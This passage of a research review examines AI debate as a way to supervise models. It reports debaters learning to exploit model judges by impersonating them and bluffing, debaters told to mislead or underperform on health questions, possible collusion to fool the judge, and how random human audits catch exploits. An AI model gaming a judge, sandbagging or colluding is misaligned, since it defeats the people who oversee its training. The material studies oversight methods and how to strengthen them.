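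The 100-word limit is likely to do more harm on other tasks. In Brown-Cohen's idealised computation, a 20-bit pointer is enough because the judge can check any single step by a fixed rule. Competition maths is fairly close to that. In a long research report, the flaw may be that two sections rest on incompatible assumptions, or that a reasonable-looking choice of data caused the result. A critic would need space to explain either one, and under the limit it might do better with a short, forceful accusation. The researchers worry that the limit makes the judge miss subtle flaws, but they did not measure how often this happened.

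The limit is also hard to set. The team could see accuracy collapse because it had the correct answers. A developer without them would still notice a critic that won nearly every debate, and could shorten the limit, but would find it much harder to notice a critic that won 10% more debates than it deserved.

### A weaker judge and a reply from the proposer

To find out when a longer debate is worth having, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its written reply under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem on its own and had to rely on the debaters. They then compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic and a rebuttal.

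The judge's MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the proposer could also rebut the critic. Held-out accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from the rebuttal.

The critic that faced the handicapped judge relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the proposal, claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and wrote its accusations in capitals. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying errors. The judge gave in easily, but the proposer could object in a reply before the verdict.

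In one printed debate, the task is to find the sum of the numerator and denominator of x + y in lowest terms, given y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. The proposer correctly finds x = 256/81 and y = 64/27, so x + y = 448/81 and the answer is 529. The critic names no mistake but urges the judge to look closely at a derivative in the proposer's working. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard and correct. The judge then accepts the solution in a few sentences.

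The proposer's replies became as emphatic as the critiques, so the researchers describe the gain as only tentative evidence for longer debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that removing the rebuttals from debates between untrained models left the judge's scores essentially unchanged. Both results can be true despite the apparent conflict, because an untrained critic has not yet learned to bluff and a reply therefore has little to correct. Elasky's team also warned against drawing conclusions about training from its test.

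With a reply, the handicapped judge's MCC fell about as fast as the standard judge's did without one, but from a lower starting point. Accuracy held up almost as well, so how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how accurate it is at the start. The lower starting point slowed learning, though.

### Debaters instructed to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate training could overcome instructions that imitate bad intentions. They told the proposer to work out the right answer in private, then present a convincing solution with a wrong answer. In some runs, they also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

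Early attempts were clumsy. One problem asked for the smallest n for which n and the whole-number parts of its second through eighth roots are all different. The proposer showed that its own method gave no solution, then answered 1024 anyway. That answer is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4096. The judge reached the right verdict only after several mistakes, including claiming that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem.

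During training, the proposer soon stopped following the instructions and began to solve the problems properly. The researchers think this happened because solving the problem is an easier way to win than hiding an error. The proposer's accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. With a critic, the judge again stayed accurate for longer. Without a critic and with the handicapped judge, the proposer spent about 20% of training unlearning the instructions and then started to exploit the judge.

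A misleading critic was harder to correct. Throughout training with the handicapped judge, it reported arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept accepting its claims. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The team says instructions of this kind are a mild test because the reward opposed them on every problem. Brown, Kirch and colleagues made a harder test by instructing debaters to underperform on only one subject. They started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had trained to answer every question wrongly, then ran debate training on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. They told the debaters to always choose option A on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training batches, and to answer normally on the rest.

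Accuracy recovered almost to its normal level on the other subjects. On health questions it recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed it further. The recovery was slow because progress on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health questions. The judges had not been accepting poor health answers; they had identified and penalised them.

Brown and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the mix of questions. When half the batch was about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. When the batch had no health questions, health accuracy barely improved. Once they removed the instruction to underperform, training on other subjects alone almost fully restored health accuracy.

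Their other experiment trained only the critic. The proposer was a frozen model that lied on half of its answers, and the team had fine-tuned the critic to believe it on health questions. When the critic accepted a health lie, a judge of strength c penalised it with probability c and otherwise rewarded it. At c = 0.1, the average reward was 0.9 for accepting the lie and 1 for exposing it, so honesty was always slightly better rewarded. Even with c = 1, the fine-tuned critic, which initially caught 8% of health lies, caught only about 74% after 6,380 steps, while a critic without the fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The weaker the judge, the further the fine-tuned critic lagged behind. The experiment does not show whether the smaller penalty or the added noise caused this larger lag.

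In Kenton's test, every problem in every batch worked against the misleading instruction. A developer who did not know where a model was underperforming could not arrange that. The DeepMind team adds in its blog post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying to win, and that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The team hopes to start training before a model has any such aim, so that the competition prevents collusion from developing.

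### Changes that did not help

The researchers tried to protect the judge without training an opponent, and every attempt failed. In one attempt, they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave the one it preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0, since a wrong solution should look worse next to a correct one. The model exploited this judge faster than it had exploited a judge of single solutions, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. The rule also works poorly on hard problems, because one solution earns the full reward even when both are wrong.

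The team also tried to make proposals easier to check by requiring short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took up capacity the model would otherwise have used for the maths.

It also replaced the learning critic with an existing model that received no training. In preliminary runs this did no better than having no critic, and neither did a version of debate that allowed draws. The researchers infer that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. That is plausible, because the proposer can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as it can with a frozen judge. But the critic's learning also produced the exploitation in the runs without word limits, so a developer cannot avoid that risk by leaving the critic untrained.

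### A critic that could not convince the judge

The critic stopped improving early in training, so the researchers tested whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with known answers, under two rewards.

In one version, the critic acted as a judge and earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones. This reward rose only slowly. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones and still struggle to convince the judge.

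Elasky's team found that an untrained critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does. The DeepMind result suggests that a critic can know more than the judge and still not help. The researchers guess that the judge may be too erratic to give the critic a clear signal, or may stick too closely to its initial judgment.

The rule for deciding the winner may contribute to the judge's errors, because the judge must rule on the final answer rather than the argument. Even if the critic exposes a gap in the reasoning, the answer might still be right by luck, so the judge has to work out the correct answer itself. That is much harder than checking a single disputed step, and it removes part of debate's theoretical advantage. A judge that ruled on the reasoning would have an easier task, but it would sometimes penalise correct answers for minor omissions.

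### Beyond competition maths

Developers most want a judge for tasks that no program can check, but the DeepMind experiment does not include any. Kenton and colleagues call this the most important open question. Their judge could test a critic's objection by redoing the algebra, as it did with the bluff about the geometric sequence. It could not check this way whether a summary leaves out the important point or whether advice is wise, so a persuasive argument might be much harder to tell from a sound one.

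The maths results may in one respect understate what debate can do, because the judge had to derive whole answers. The critic might help more on a task where the judge could rule on a specific flaw, such as a false sentence in a summary. Nobody has tested this in training.

Evidence from other subjects comes from debates without training. The DeepMind team cites a test by Arcadia Alignment in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Carro and colleagues, whose model judges seldom gained from debate, also had panels of judges discuss a case afterwards. In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their view more often than minority judges who were wrong. In panels of different models, those who were wrong gave up their view more often. Kenton's eight votes come from one model without discussion, so they avoid this effect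 but still share the model's biases.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the debate result. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because the maths problems, the training algorithm and the starting version of the debater are all private. Wang has in effect repeated the half of the experiment without an opponent, but those models fooled their judges with ordinary wrong solutions and did not impersonate anyone. Defending against one visible trick, for example by deleting sentences written in the judge's voice, would therefore probably not be enough.

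For tasks without checkable answers, Kenton and colleagues propose to train small debaters with a small judge and measure the results with a stronger model not used in training. This would show whether an opponent keeps the small judge in agreement with the stronger model, but not whether the stronger model is right. If the two models share a weakness, debaters could learn to exploit it without lowering either score. The same concern applies to the maths experiment, where the judge and debaters have similar designs and training data. People supervising a model far more capable than themselves might make quite different mistakes.

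## How capable does the judge have to be?

A judge can rule on a problem it cannot solve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky's team studied when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of hard abstract puzzles alone. When it instead had to say whether a stronger model's answer was correct, and could read a critic's comments, it was right on 92% of the same puzzles. The team trained no debaters, so its results describe the reward a judge would give at the start of training.

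### Five pairs of models

In each of five pairings, a stronger model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same company judges. The tasks are 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program works, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver uses a few examples to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge always sees the whole problem and answer. In the debate condition, the critic first states whether it agrees with the answer. Unlike the critics in the training runs, it loses nothing by agreeing with a correct answer.

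Elasky's team scores the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy overstates the ability of a judge that tends to accept answers. F1 for correct answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts used in the Matthews coefficient. A second F1 scores the rejection of wrong answers in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has F1 scores of 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

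| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge does its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
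| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the team considers more reliable. The gains in plain accuracy are smaller than they look in the table. The judge's error rate fell from 19% to 8% for Gemini, from 30% to 19% for Opus and from 20% to 12% for the larger Qwen models.

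How well a judge solves the puzzles itself does not explain the split, since the two judges that solved the fewest gained about as much as any. Extra text does not explain it either, because when the team gave the Qwen judges a second independent consultant in place of a critic, one did no better and the other did worse.

### What the critic has to add

Elasky's team proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic tells it.

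Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, but whether the critic could help the judge depended on its lead over the judge. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could benefit from the critic's arguments.

Two of the printed debates show what checking involves. One problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when every other node is a child of the root, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge retraced the program on the sample inputs, found they all worked and accepted the program. With a critic that brought up the lower bound, the judge derived the bound for itself, tried an input neither debater had run, and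 rejected the program.

In the other debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when n = 0. The judge made a table of test cases, and in the row for n = 0 it described the program as having a special rule that is not in the code. It accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. The checking rates in the table come from Claude Opus, which labelled samples of the verdicts, and no person has verified its labels. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge simply copied the critic. Elasky's team later reported that on code the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it recognises correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems explain some of that drop,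 but the team now suspects that much of the judging is agreeing with the critic without checking.

A judge that follows the critic because the critic is usually right would be harmless if the critic were honest, but the judge will keep following it after training has taught it to bluff.

Instructing the judge to check more carefully does not reliably help. The original instructions required the judge to verify independently and find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. On one problem, the proposer and critic had both correctly said that the program worked, but the judge invented a bug to meet this requirement, even though the line above the supposed bug prevented it. Removing the instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancy by eight points but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

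### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Nearly all of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The share of cases that ended with an accepted wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pairing. The share that ended with a rejected correct answer stayed below 4% throughout.

Elasky's team thinks correcting wrong acceptances is more valuable for training than correcting wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. Youden's J counts the two errors equally, so it doesn't capture this difference. One source of the difference is how the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem.

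Suppose one of eight attempts at a hard problem is correct. If the judge rejects it with the others, all eight receive 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. If the judge accepts it together with one wrong attempt, the average reward is 0.25, both accepted attempts score 0.75 above it, and half of the reinforcement goes to the wrong answer. This asymmetry between false rejections and false acceptances is largest on hard problems and mostly disappears on easy ones. If seven of eight attempts are correct and the judge rejects one of the seven along with the wrong attempt, both score 0.75 below the average, so training discourages them equally.

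### How much five pairings establish

Five pairings are very few for a rule with two conditions, and the team presents the rule as a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show whether failing only one would have prevented a gain. Those two pairings were also both on code, while two of the three successful ones were on puzzles. The study could have missed real gains of up to about three points in the gpt-oss pairing and five in the smaller Qwen pairing.

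Elasky's team has since added competition maths, with three more pairings. Debate beat consultancy again for the larger Qwen models, and also for the gpt-oss models, which had gained nothing on code, so whether a judge benefits depends on the task as well as the models. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after debate, but it also scored 0.75 when it read the answer without any speeches. The critic had therefore only restored the accuracy that the judge lost by hearing the proposer's one-sided defence.

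### Imitating training by selection

Arcadia Alignment imitates training by selecting among many samples instead of doing a training run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to each question, and the team adds 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of about 52,500 calls and $500 per question. A weaker open model then reads each exchange, and the score is its probability of answering "yes, this is correct".

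The researchers can optimise either player by selection. An optimised critic submits whichever of m critiques lowers the judge's score the most. An optimised proposer submits whichever of n solutions scores best against that critic. Raising n and m separately shows what each player's improvement contributes.

On the ten programming problems, a critic that simply followed its prompt stopped selection from making the answers worse, and it also helped on formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten critiques, rather than using a single one, did not detectably change proposer accuracy on code, puzzles or proofs. A rebuttal improved accuracy on code and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

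The result does not show that an optimised critic is useless. The main experiments cover 28 questions, and the estimates grow noisier as selection narrows to a few extreme critiques. A better critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding a numerical counterexample. On another problem, none of the sampled critiques contained a working counterexample, and selecting the most convincing one made matters worse.

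In one of the printed successes, the judge rejected a wrong formula because of a critique that was also wrong. A proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped tree with N arms of length M. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique worked through this case, also arrived at 6, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique arrived at 4, declared the formula refuted and lowered the score to 0. The true value is 5, because the first step always reaches one end, and reaching the other then takes four more on average. The judge had to answer in one word, so it had no room to check either critique's sum.

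A follow-up posted beneath the results compares two ways to use additional critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques raised accuracy a great deal, while picking out the most damaging critique added little, except on code when the proposer could also reply. A developer who wants better verdicts may therefore be better off collecting several independent critiques before trying to train a stronger critic.

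This finding is compatible with the DeepMind training runs, even though a critic that did not learn was no better there than no critic. Selection only picks among solutions that Sonnet already writes, whereas a proposer in training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

### An earlier, mixed result

The idea that a judge can be too weak or too strong to benefit from debate goes back to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On nine tasks with 128 questions each, the team compared the judge's choice between two answers after a debate with its choice when it answered alone.

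Where only the debaters could read the source article, debate helped every judge except Gemma. Where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The researchers suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn anything from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from, which fits the later finding that a critic must have more knowledge than the judge.

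In another test, the speaker chose which answer to defend. A judge that heard only this speaker usually agreed, whether the speaker was right or wrong. When an opponent also argued, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

However, letting the 2024 judges reason in writing before they ruled either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The team guesses that weak judges trusted their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. In the 2026 pairings, the judges that did their own checking were the ones that gained. Checking probably helps only judges that are good enough at it, and most of the 2024 judges may not have been.

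### Last year's model or the strongest one

Researchers disagree about which model will, or should, serve as the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use one from the previous generation. An older model is available before training starts, and the developer has had time to study its faults. Experiments with a weaker judge also more closely resemble the situation of people supervising models more capable than themselves.

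Wells and colleagues have come to think that developers may prefer to use their strongest model as the judge. Developers seem to believe that their newest models are at least as well aligned as the older ones, and if so, an older judge would be less able without being more trustworthy. Their proposal requires that people can judge the small points that ultimately decide a debate, so that the developer can fine-tune the judge until it matches people on those points. For other tasks, they write, success would depend on the judge's training generalising well. They still want experiments with weaker judges, because these show what might happen when people do the judging.

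The two positions differ less than they seem to, because even the strongest judge is frozen while the debaters keep learning, so in a long enough run it ends up a generation behind them.

Elasky's team provides some evidence on the effect of a stronger judge. It kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates on code and replaced the 35B judge with a 122B one, under both the original and the simpler instructions.

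| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 122B, original | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 |

A stronger judge did much better in consultancy but no better in debate. The small judge with a critic scored higher than the large judge without one, so on this task adding a critic made up for the weaker judge. In the last row, debate's remaining two-point advantage could be due to chance.

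These scores describe untrained debaters. During training, a judge's ability affects how long its verdicts stay useful. Wells's stronger judge deteriorated more slowly than the weaker one, and DeepMind's deliberately weakened judge deteriorated faster than the standard one. A developer with a good critic may find that a small judge looks sufficient at first and discover its weakness only later. But a stronger judge costs more for each of tens of thousands of verdicts.

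### Shared blind spots

A judge that resembles the debaters may overlook the same errors. In self-play the critic has the same weights as the proposer, so it is likely to miss the mistakes the proposer misses in its own work. When Opus 4.6 critiqued answers from another copy of itself, it endorsed about half of the wrong ones. On the puzzles, judges that accepted a wrong answer had almost always adopted the proposer's rule without testing it independently. All the pairings came from a single model family, so the study cannot show whether these errors came from family resemblance or from a general tendency to accept the first explanation one reads. Elasky's team considers shared failures the more likely danger and planned to test judges from other families.

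Studies of fixed questions suggest that such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. If a proposer and a judge are both wrong on the same 15% of questions, a judge that marks answers against its own would accept a shared mistake on 9% of all questions instead of 5%.

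The team also used models as judges in this way. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted errors it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. A proposer that becomes more accurate than its judge will be underrated in the same way unless the critic's arguments or its own can persuade the judge.

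The same kind of favouritism appears across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The effect was larger for small judges, which is an argument for using a stronger one.

Choosing a judge from another company seems to reduce the overlap only partly. In the collection of 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about two points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about five points more. In a second collection of 349 open models, company and architecture had larger effects, about seven and eight points, and accuracy had a smaller one. In both collections, the most accurate models converged on the same mistakes, so the strongest judge may also be one of the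 most similar to the debaters.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of their ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent judges equivalent to n judges with correlation ρ. By this formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and a hundred with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

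Using a different type of judge does not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to score text against a rubric. The two types made correlated errors, even when the researchers switched to each company's more capable version.

None of these studies trained a debater against its judge, so they show that shared mistakes exist but not how quickly debaters would learn to use them. Wells's runs come closest to testing this, but the judge from another family was also much weaker than the other judge, so we can't separate the effect of family from that of ability.

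## How can a small number of human verdicts correct a model judge?

Suppose people judge a random 2% of the 51,200 debates in a training run. That comes to 1,024 verdicts, or about 170 hours of work at ten minutes each. Roughly ten of the 512 debates in each training step go to a person. The developer can use this audit sample to measure how often people disagree with the model judge, correct the reward, retrain the judge on current debates, and decide when to stop training or change the rules.

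No published debate experiment appears to have used human verdicts to correct the judge's rewards, or retrained the judge on fresh human labels, while debaters were learning from its verdicts. Arnesen's team tuned its judge on human verdicts, but only before training began. Radhakrishnan updated the judge while the debaters trained, but used known answers instead of human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues never updated theirs. The methods for correcting rewards come from statistics, survey research and image generation, and the practice of retraining on fresh human labels comes from chat assistants.

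### Measuring disagreement

If people disagree with the model judge on 102 of the 1,024 debates, the estimated disagreement rate is 10%. Its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,024), or about one percentage point, so the true rate probably lies between 8% and 12%. The precision depends on the number of human verdicts and hardly at all on the size of the run, so a run a hundred times longer would need no more verdicts for an equally precise estimate.

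The direction of the disagreements can also suggest which debater is exploiting the judge. Suppose the judge accepted 768 of the audited proposals and people reject 61 of those, or 8%. It rejected the other 256, and people accept 41 of them, or 16%. People then overturn the judge's rejections twice as often as its acceptances, which suggests that the critic is exploiting it. The same counts give Youden's J, with human verdicts as the truth. The judge accepted 94.5% of the proposals that people accept and 22.1% of those that people reject, so J, the difference, is 0.72.

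An average over the whole run can hide a judge that is getting worse. Ten training steps contain only about 102 audits, which gives a standard error of three points. A developer who looks at ten steps at a time would probably notice a rise from 10% to 20% but not one from 10% to 13%.

Auditors should not see the model judge's verdict before giving their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three people who had not seen the model's candidate answers were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that had. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% against 61.7%), because the groups that saw the answers did better where the model was right. The comparison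 is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, auditors who read the judge's reasoning would disagree with the judge less often, even if the judge were no better.

### Correcting the reward

Human verdicts correct only 2% of the rewards if each one is used, in the obvious way, to overrule the model's verdict on that debate. If the debaters have found a tone that the model judge favours, that tone is still rewarded in the other 98% of debates, and training continues to reinforce it.

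A developer can instead let each audited debate stand in for the 49 that nobody read. Let f be the model judge's verdict (1 if it accepts the proposal, 0 if it rejects it), h the human verdict on the same scale, and p the probability that a person judges the debate. If nobody judges it, the proposer's reward is f. If somebody does, the reward is f + (h − f)/p. Averaged over the random draw, the reward for a debate is

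(1 − p) × f + p × [f + (h − f)/p] = f + (h − f) = h

So on average the proposer earns exactly what a person would have given it. With p at 2%, the possible rewards are these:

| Model judge | Person | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Does not read the debate | 1 |
| Accepts | Accepts | 1 |
| Accepts | Rejects | −49 |
| Rejects | Does not read the debate | 0 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 0 |
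| Rejects | Accepts | 50 |

Suppose the same trick gets a wrong answer past the model judge in a hundred debates. A person reviews two of them and rejects the answer, so those two earn −49 each, while the other 98 earn 1 each. The total is zero, as if people had rejected all hundred. This holds however bad the model judge is, as long as the debates for human review are chosen at random and the debaters cannot tell beforehand which ones a person will read.

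The correction adds noise only when the person and the judge disagree. The reward then shifts by 1/p = 50 with probability p, which adds a variance of 1/p − 1 = 49. With 10% disagreement, the added variance averages 4.9 per debate. If people accept 70% of proposals, rewards taken directly from human verdicts have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Adding 4.9 makes the variance about 24 times as large, so training would need roughly 24 times as many debates to get an equally precise signal.

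Correcting a model judge with human verdicts is worthwhile only for errors that debaters can learn to cause. Random errors just mean that training needs more of the model's verdicts. A judge that errs at random 10% of the time has a J of 0.8, so by the 1/J² rule training needs only about 1.6 times as many verdicts from it as from a perfect judge.

The noise is worst in comparisons between attempts at the same problem, where the training algorithm is most sensitive to it. Only 15% of groups of eight contain an audited debate. Suppose the judge accepts all eight attempts in such a group and a person rejects the one they read. The rewards are seven 1s and a −49, with an average of −5.25. The algorithm pushes hard against the audited attempt and treats the other seven as great successes, although they may have the same flaw. These pushes cancel out over many groups, but a run of 100 steps may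 be too short. Capping the extreme rewards would stabilize training but bring back part of the judge's bias.

### Averages and prediction-powered inference

The same formula works much better for averages. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the share of all 51,200 proposals that people would accept. The 1,024 human verdicts alone give a standard error of 1.4 points. The average of the corrected rewards, which also use the model's verdicts, has a standard error of √((0.21 + 4.9)/51,200), or 1.0 point. It would take about 2,100 human verdicts alone to match that, so the model judge has in effect doubled the sample. For a single training step of 512 debates, however, the standard error is still 10 points.

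Statisticians call this kind of estimate prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. It combines a small sample of trusted labels with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled sample, and it gives valid confidence intervals without assuming that the predictions are good. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, write the variance of the average over n cases as

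(1/n) × (Var(h) + E[(h − f)² × (1/p − 1)])

where E stands for the average over cases. This is the source of the 4.9. The formula also shows when the model judge is useless. For yes-or-no verdicts, its predictions sharpen the estimate only if the disagreement rate is below Var(h), which is 21% in this example. With a judge that disagreed with people 30% of the time, the developer would do better to ignore it and average the human verdicts. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids the problem by adjusting how much weight the predictions get.

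Researchers now widely evaluate AI systems with prediction-powered inference, in which a model grades most answers and people grade a few. Most of this work assumes that earlier results do not affect which cases people grade. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption and ranks models from pairwise comparisons when earlier verdicts influence which pair people see next. A developer could rank saved versions of a debater this way, though nobody seems to have done so.

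An intermediate option is to correct a whole category of debates at once. In the earlier example of a persuasive tone, the confident proposer (right 60% of the time) earned 0.68 and the plain one (right 70% of the time) earned 0.62. Suppose people correctly judge 512 debates of each kind. They accept about 60% of the confident proposer's answers and 70% of the plain one's, so the developer learns that the model judge's rewards are 0.08 too high for the confident tone and 0.08 too low for the plain style, each with a standard error of about 0.02. Subtracting 0.08 from every confident reward and adding 0.08 to every plain one puts the better proposer ahead, without any rewards of −49. But this uses the entire audit budget on one trick, and the developer has to suspect the trick before sorting the debates by it.

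### The corrected label in preference learning

The closest test of the correction in training is *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which trained two image generators with direct preference optimization on pairs of pictures. People labelled a quarter of the pairs, and a vision-language model that agreed with people about 80% of the time labelled the rest. For the pairs with human labels, the method uses the target f + (h − f)/p, where f is the model's label, h is the human label and p is the share of pairs that people labelled. With p at 25%, a correction multiplies the disagreement by 4 instead of 50, and the added variance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

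The table shows results for the smaller image model on one set of 5,000 pairs. PickScore automatically predicts which pictures people would prefer.

| Labels used in training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from the model, uncorrected | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from the model, corrected | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

Adding the model's labels without a correction gave a slightly worse result than using the human labels alone, while the corrected mixture matched training on four times as many human labels. The differences are small, and on a second dataset the uncorrected mixture scored slightly higher than the corrected one (21.69 against 21.66). In another test the researchers kept about 1,200 human labels and raised the number of model labels to 98,000, so people had labelled little more than 1% of the pairs. The corrected version scored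 21.89 and the uncorrected one 21.69. The method can therefore still work when people label less than 2% of the pairs, although the extra 95,000 model labels did not raise the score above the 21.91 from the first test.

The pictures in that test were fixed before training, so the image model could not learn to produce pictures that fooled the labeller. Debate is hard because the debaters can learn to fool the judge. The judge rules on new debates at every training step, and each debate's reward is used once before the debaters change.

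Related methods exist for language models and for reinforcement learning. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a preference-learning method that converges on the right answer if either the model of human preferences or the model of the starting policy is right. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) combines a few runs in an accurate simulator with many in a faster, less accurate one. It computes the training update from the accurate runs and uses the others to cancel part of the noise. The update stays correct on average and is less noisy whenever the two simulators' results correlate. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) develops the same idea for biased simulation data. In debate training, the human would replace the accurate simulator and the model judge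 would replace the faster one. But these methods need enough accurate samples at each step to compute an update, and ten human verdicts may be too few.

### The chance of meeting an exploit

An audit can also reveal an exploit that nobody anticipated. If the exploit appears in a share q of debates and people judge n random debates, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For an exploit in 1% of debates, 300 audits give a 95% chance of including at least one example.

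At ten audits per step, 300 audits take 29 steps and 50 hours of human work. By then the judge has ruled on about 15,000 debates, 150 of which contained the exploit. An exploit can spread widely in that time. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, impersonation had reached about 90% of solutions by the equivalent of step 30 in a 100-step run.

A spreading exploit is easier to catch, though, because its share of debates, q, grows. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of debates and its share doubles every three steps. The chance that a person has read at least one example passes 95% at about step 18, when the exploit appears in 6% of debates. If the exploit were already in 10% of debates, a 95% chance of catching it would take only 29 audits, or three steps. Random audits therefore tend to miss an exploit while it is rare but are fairly good at finding it before it takes over.

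This assumes that the human verdicts arrive immediately. A 100-step run can finish overnight, and 170 hours of judging would then need about 17 people working through the night. One person would need more than four working weeks, so most of their verdicts would arrive long after the run had ended.

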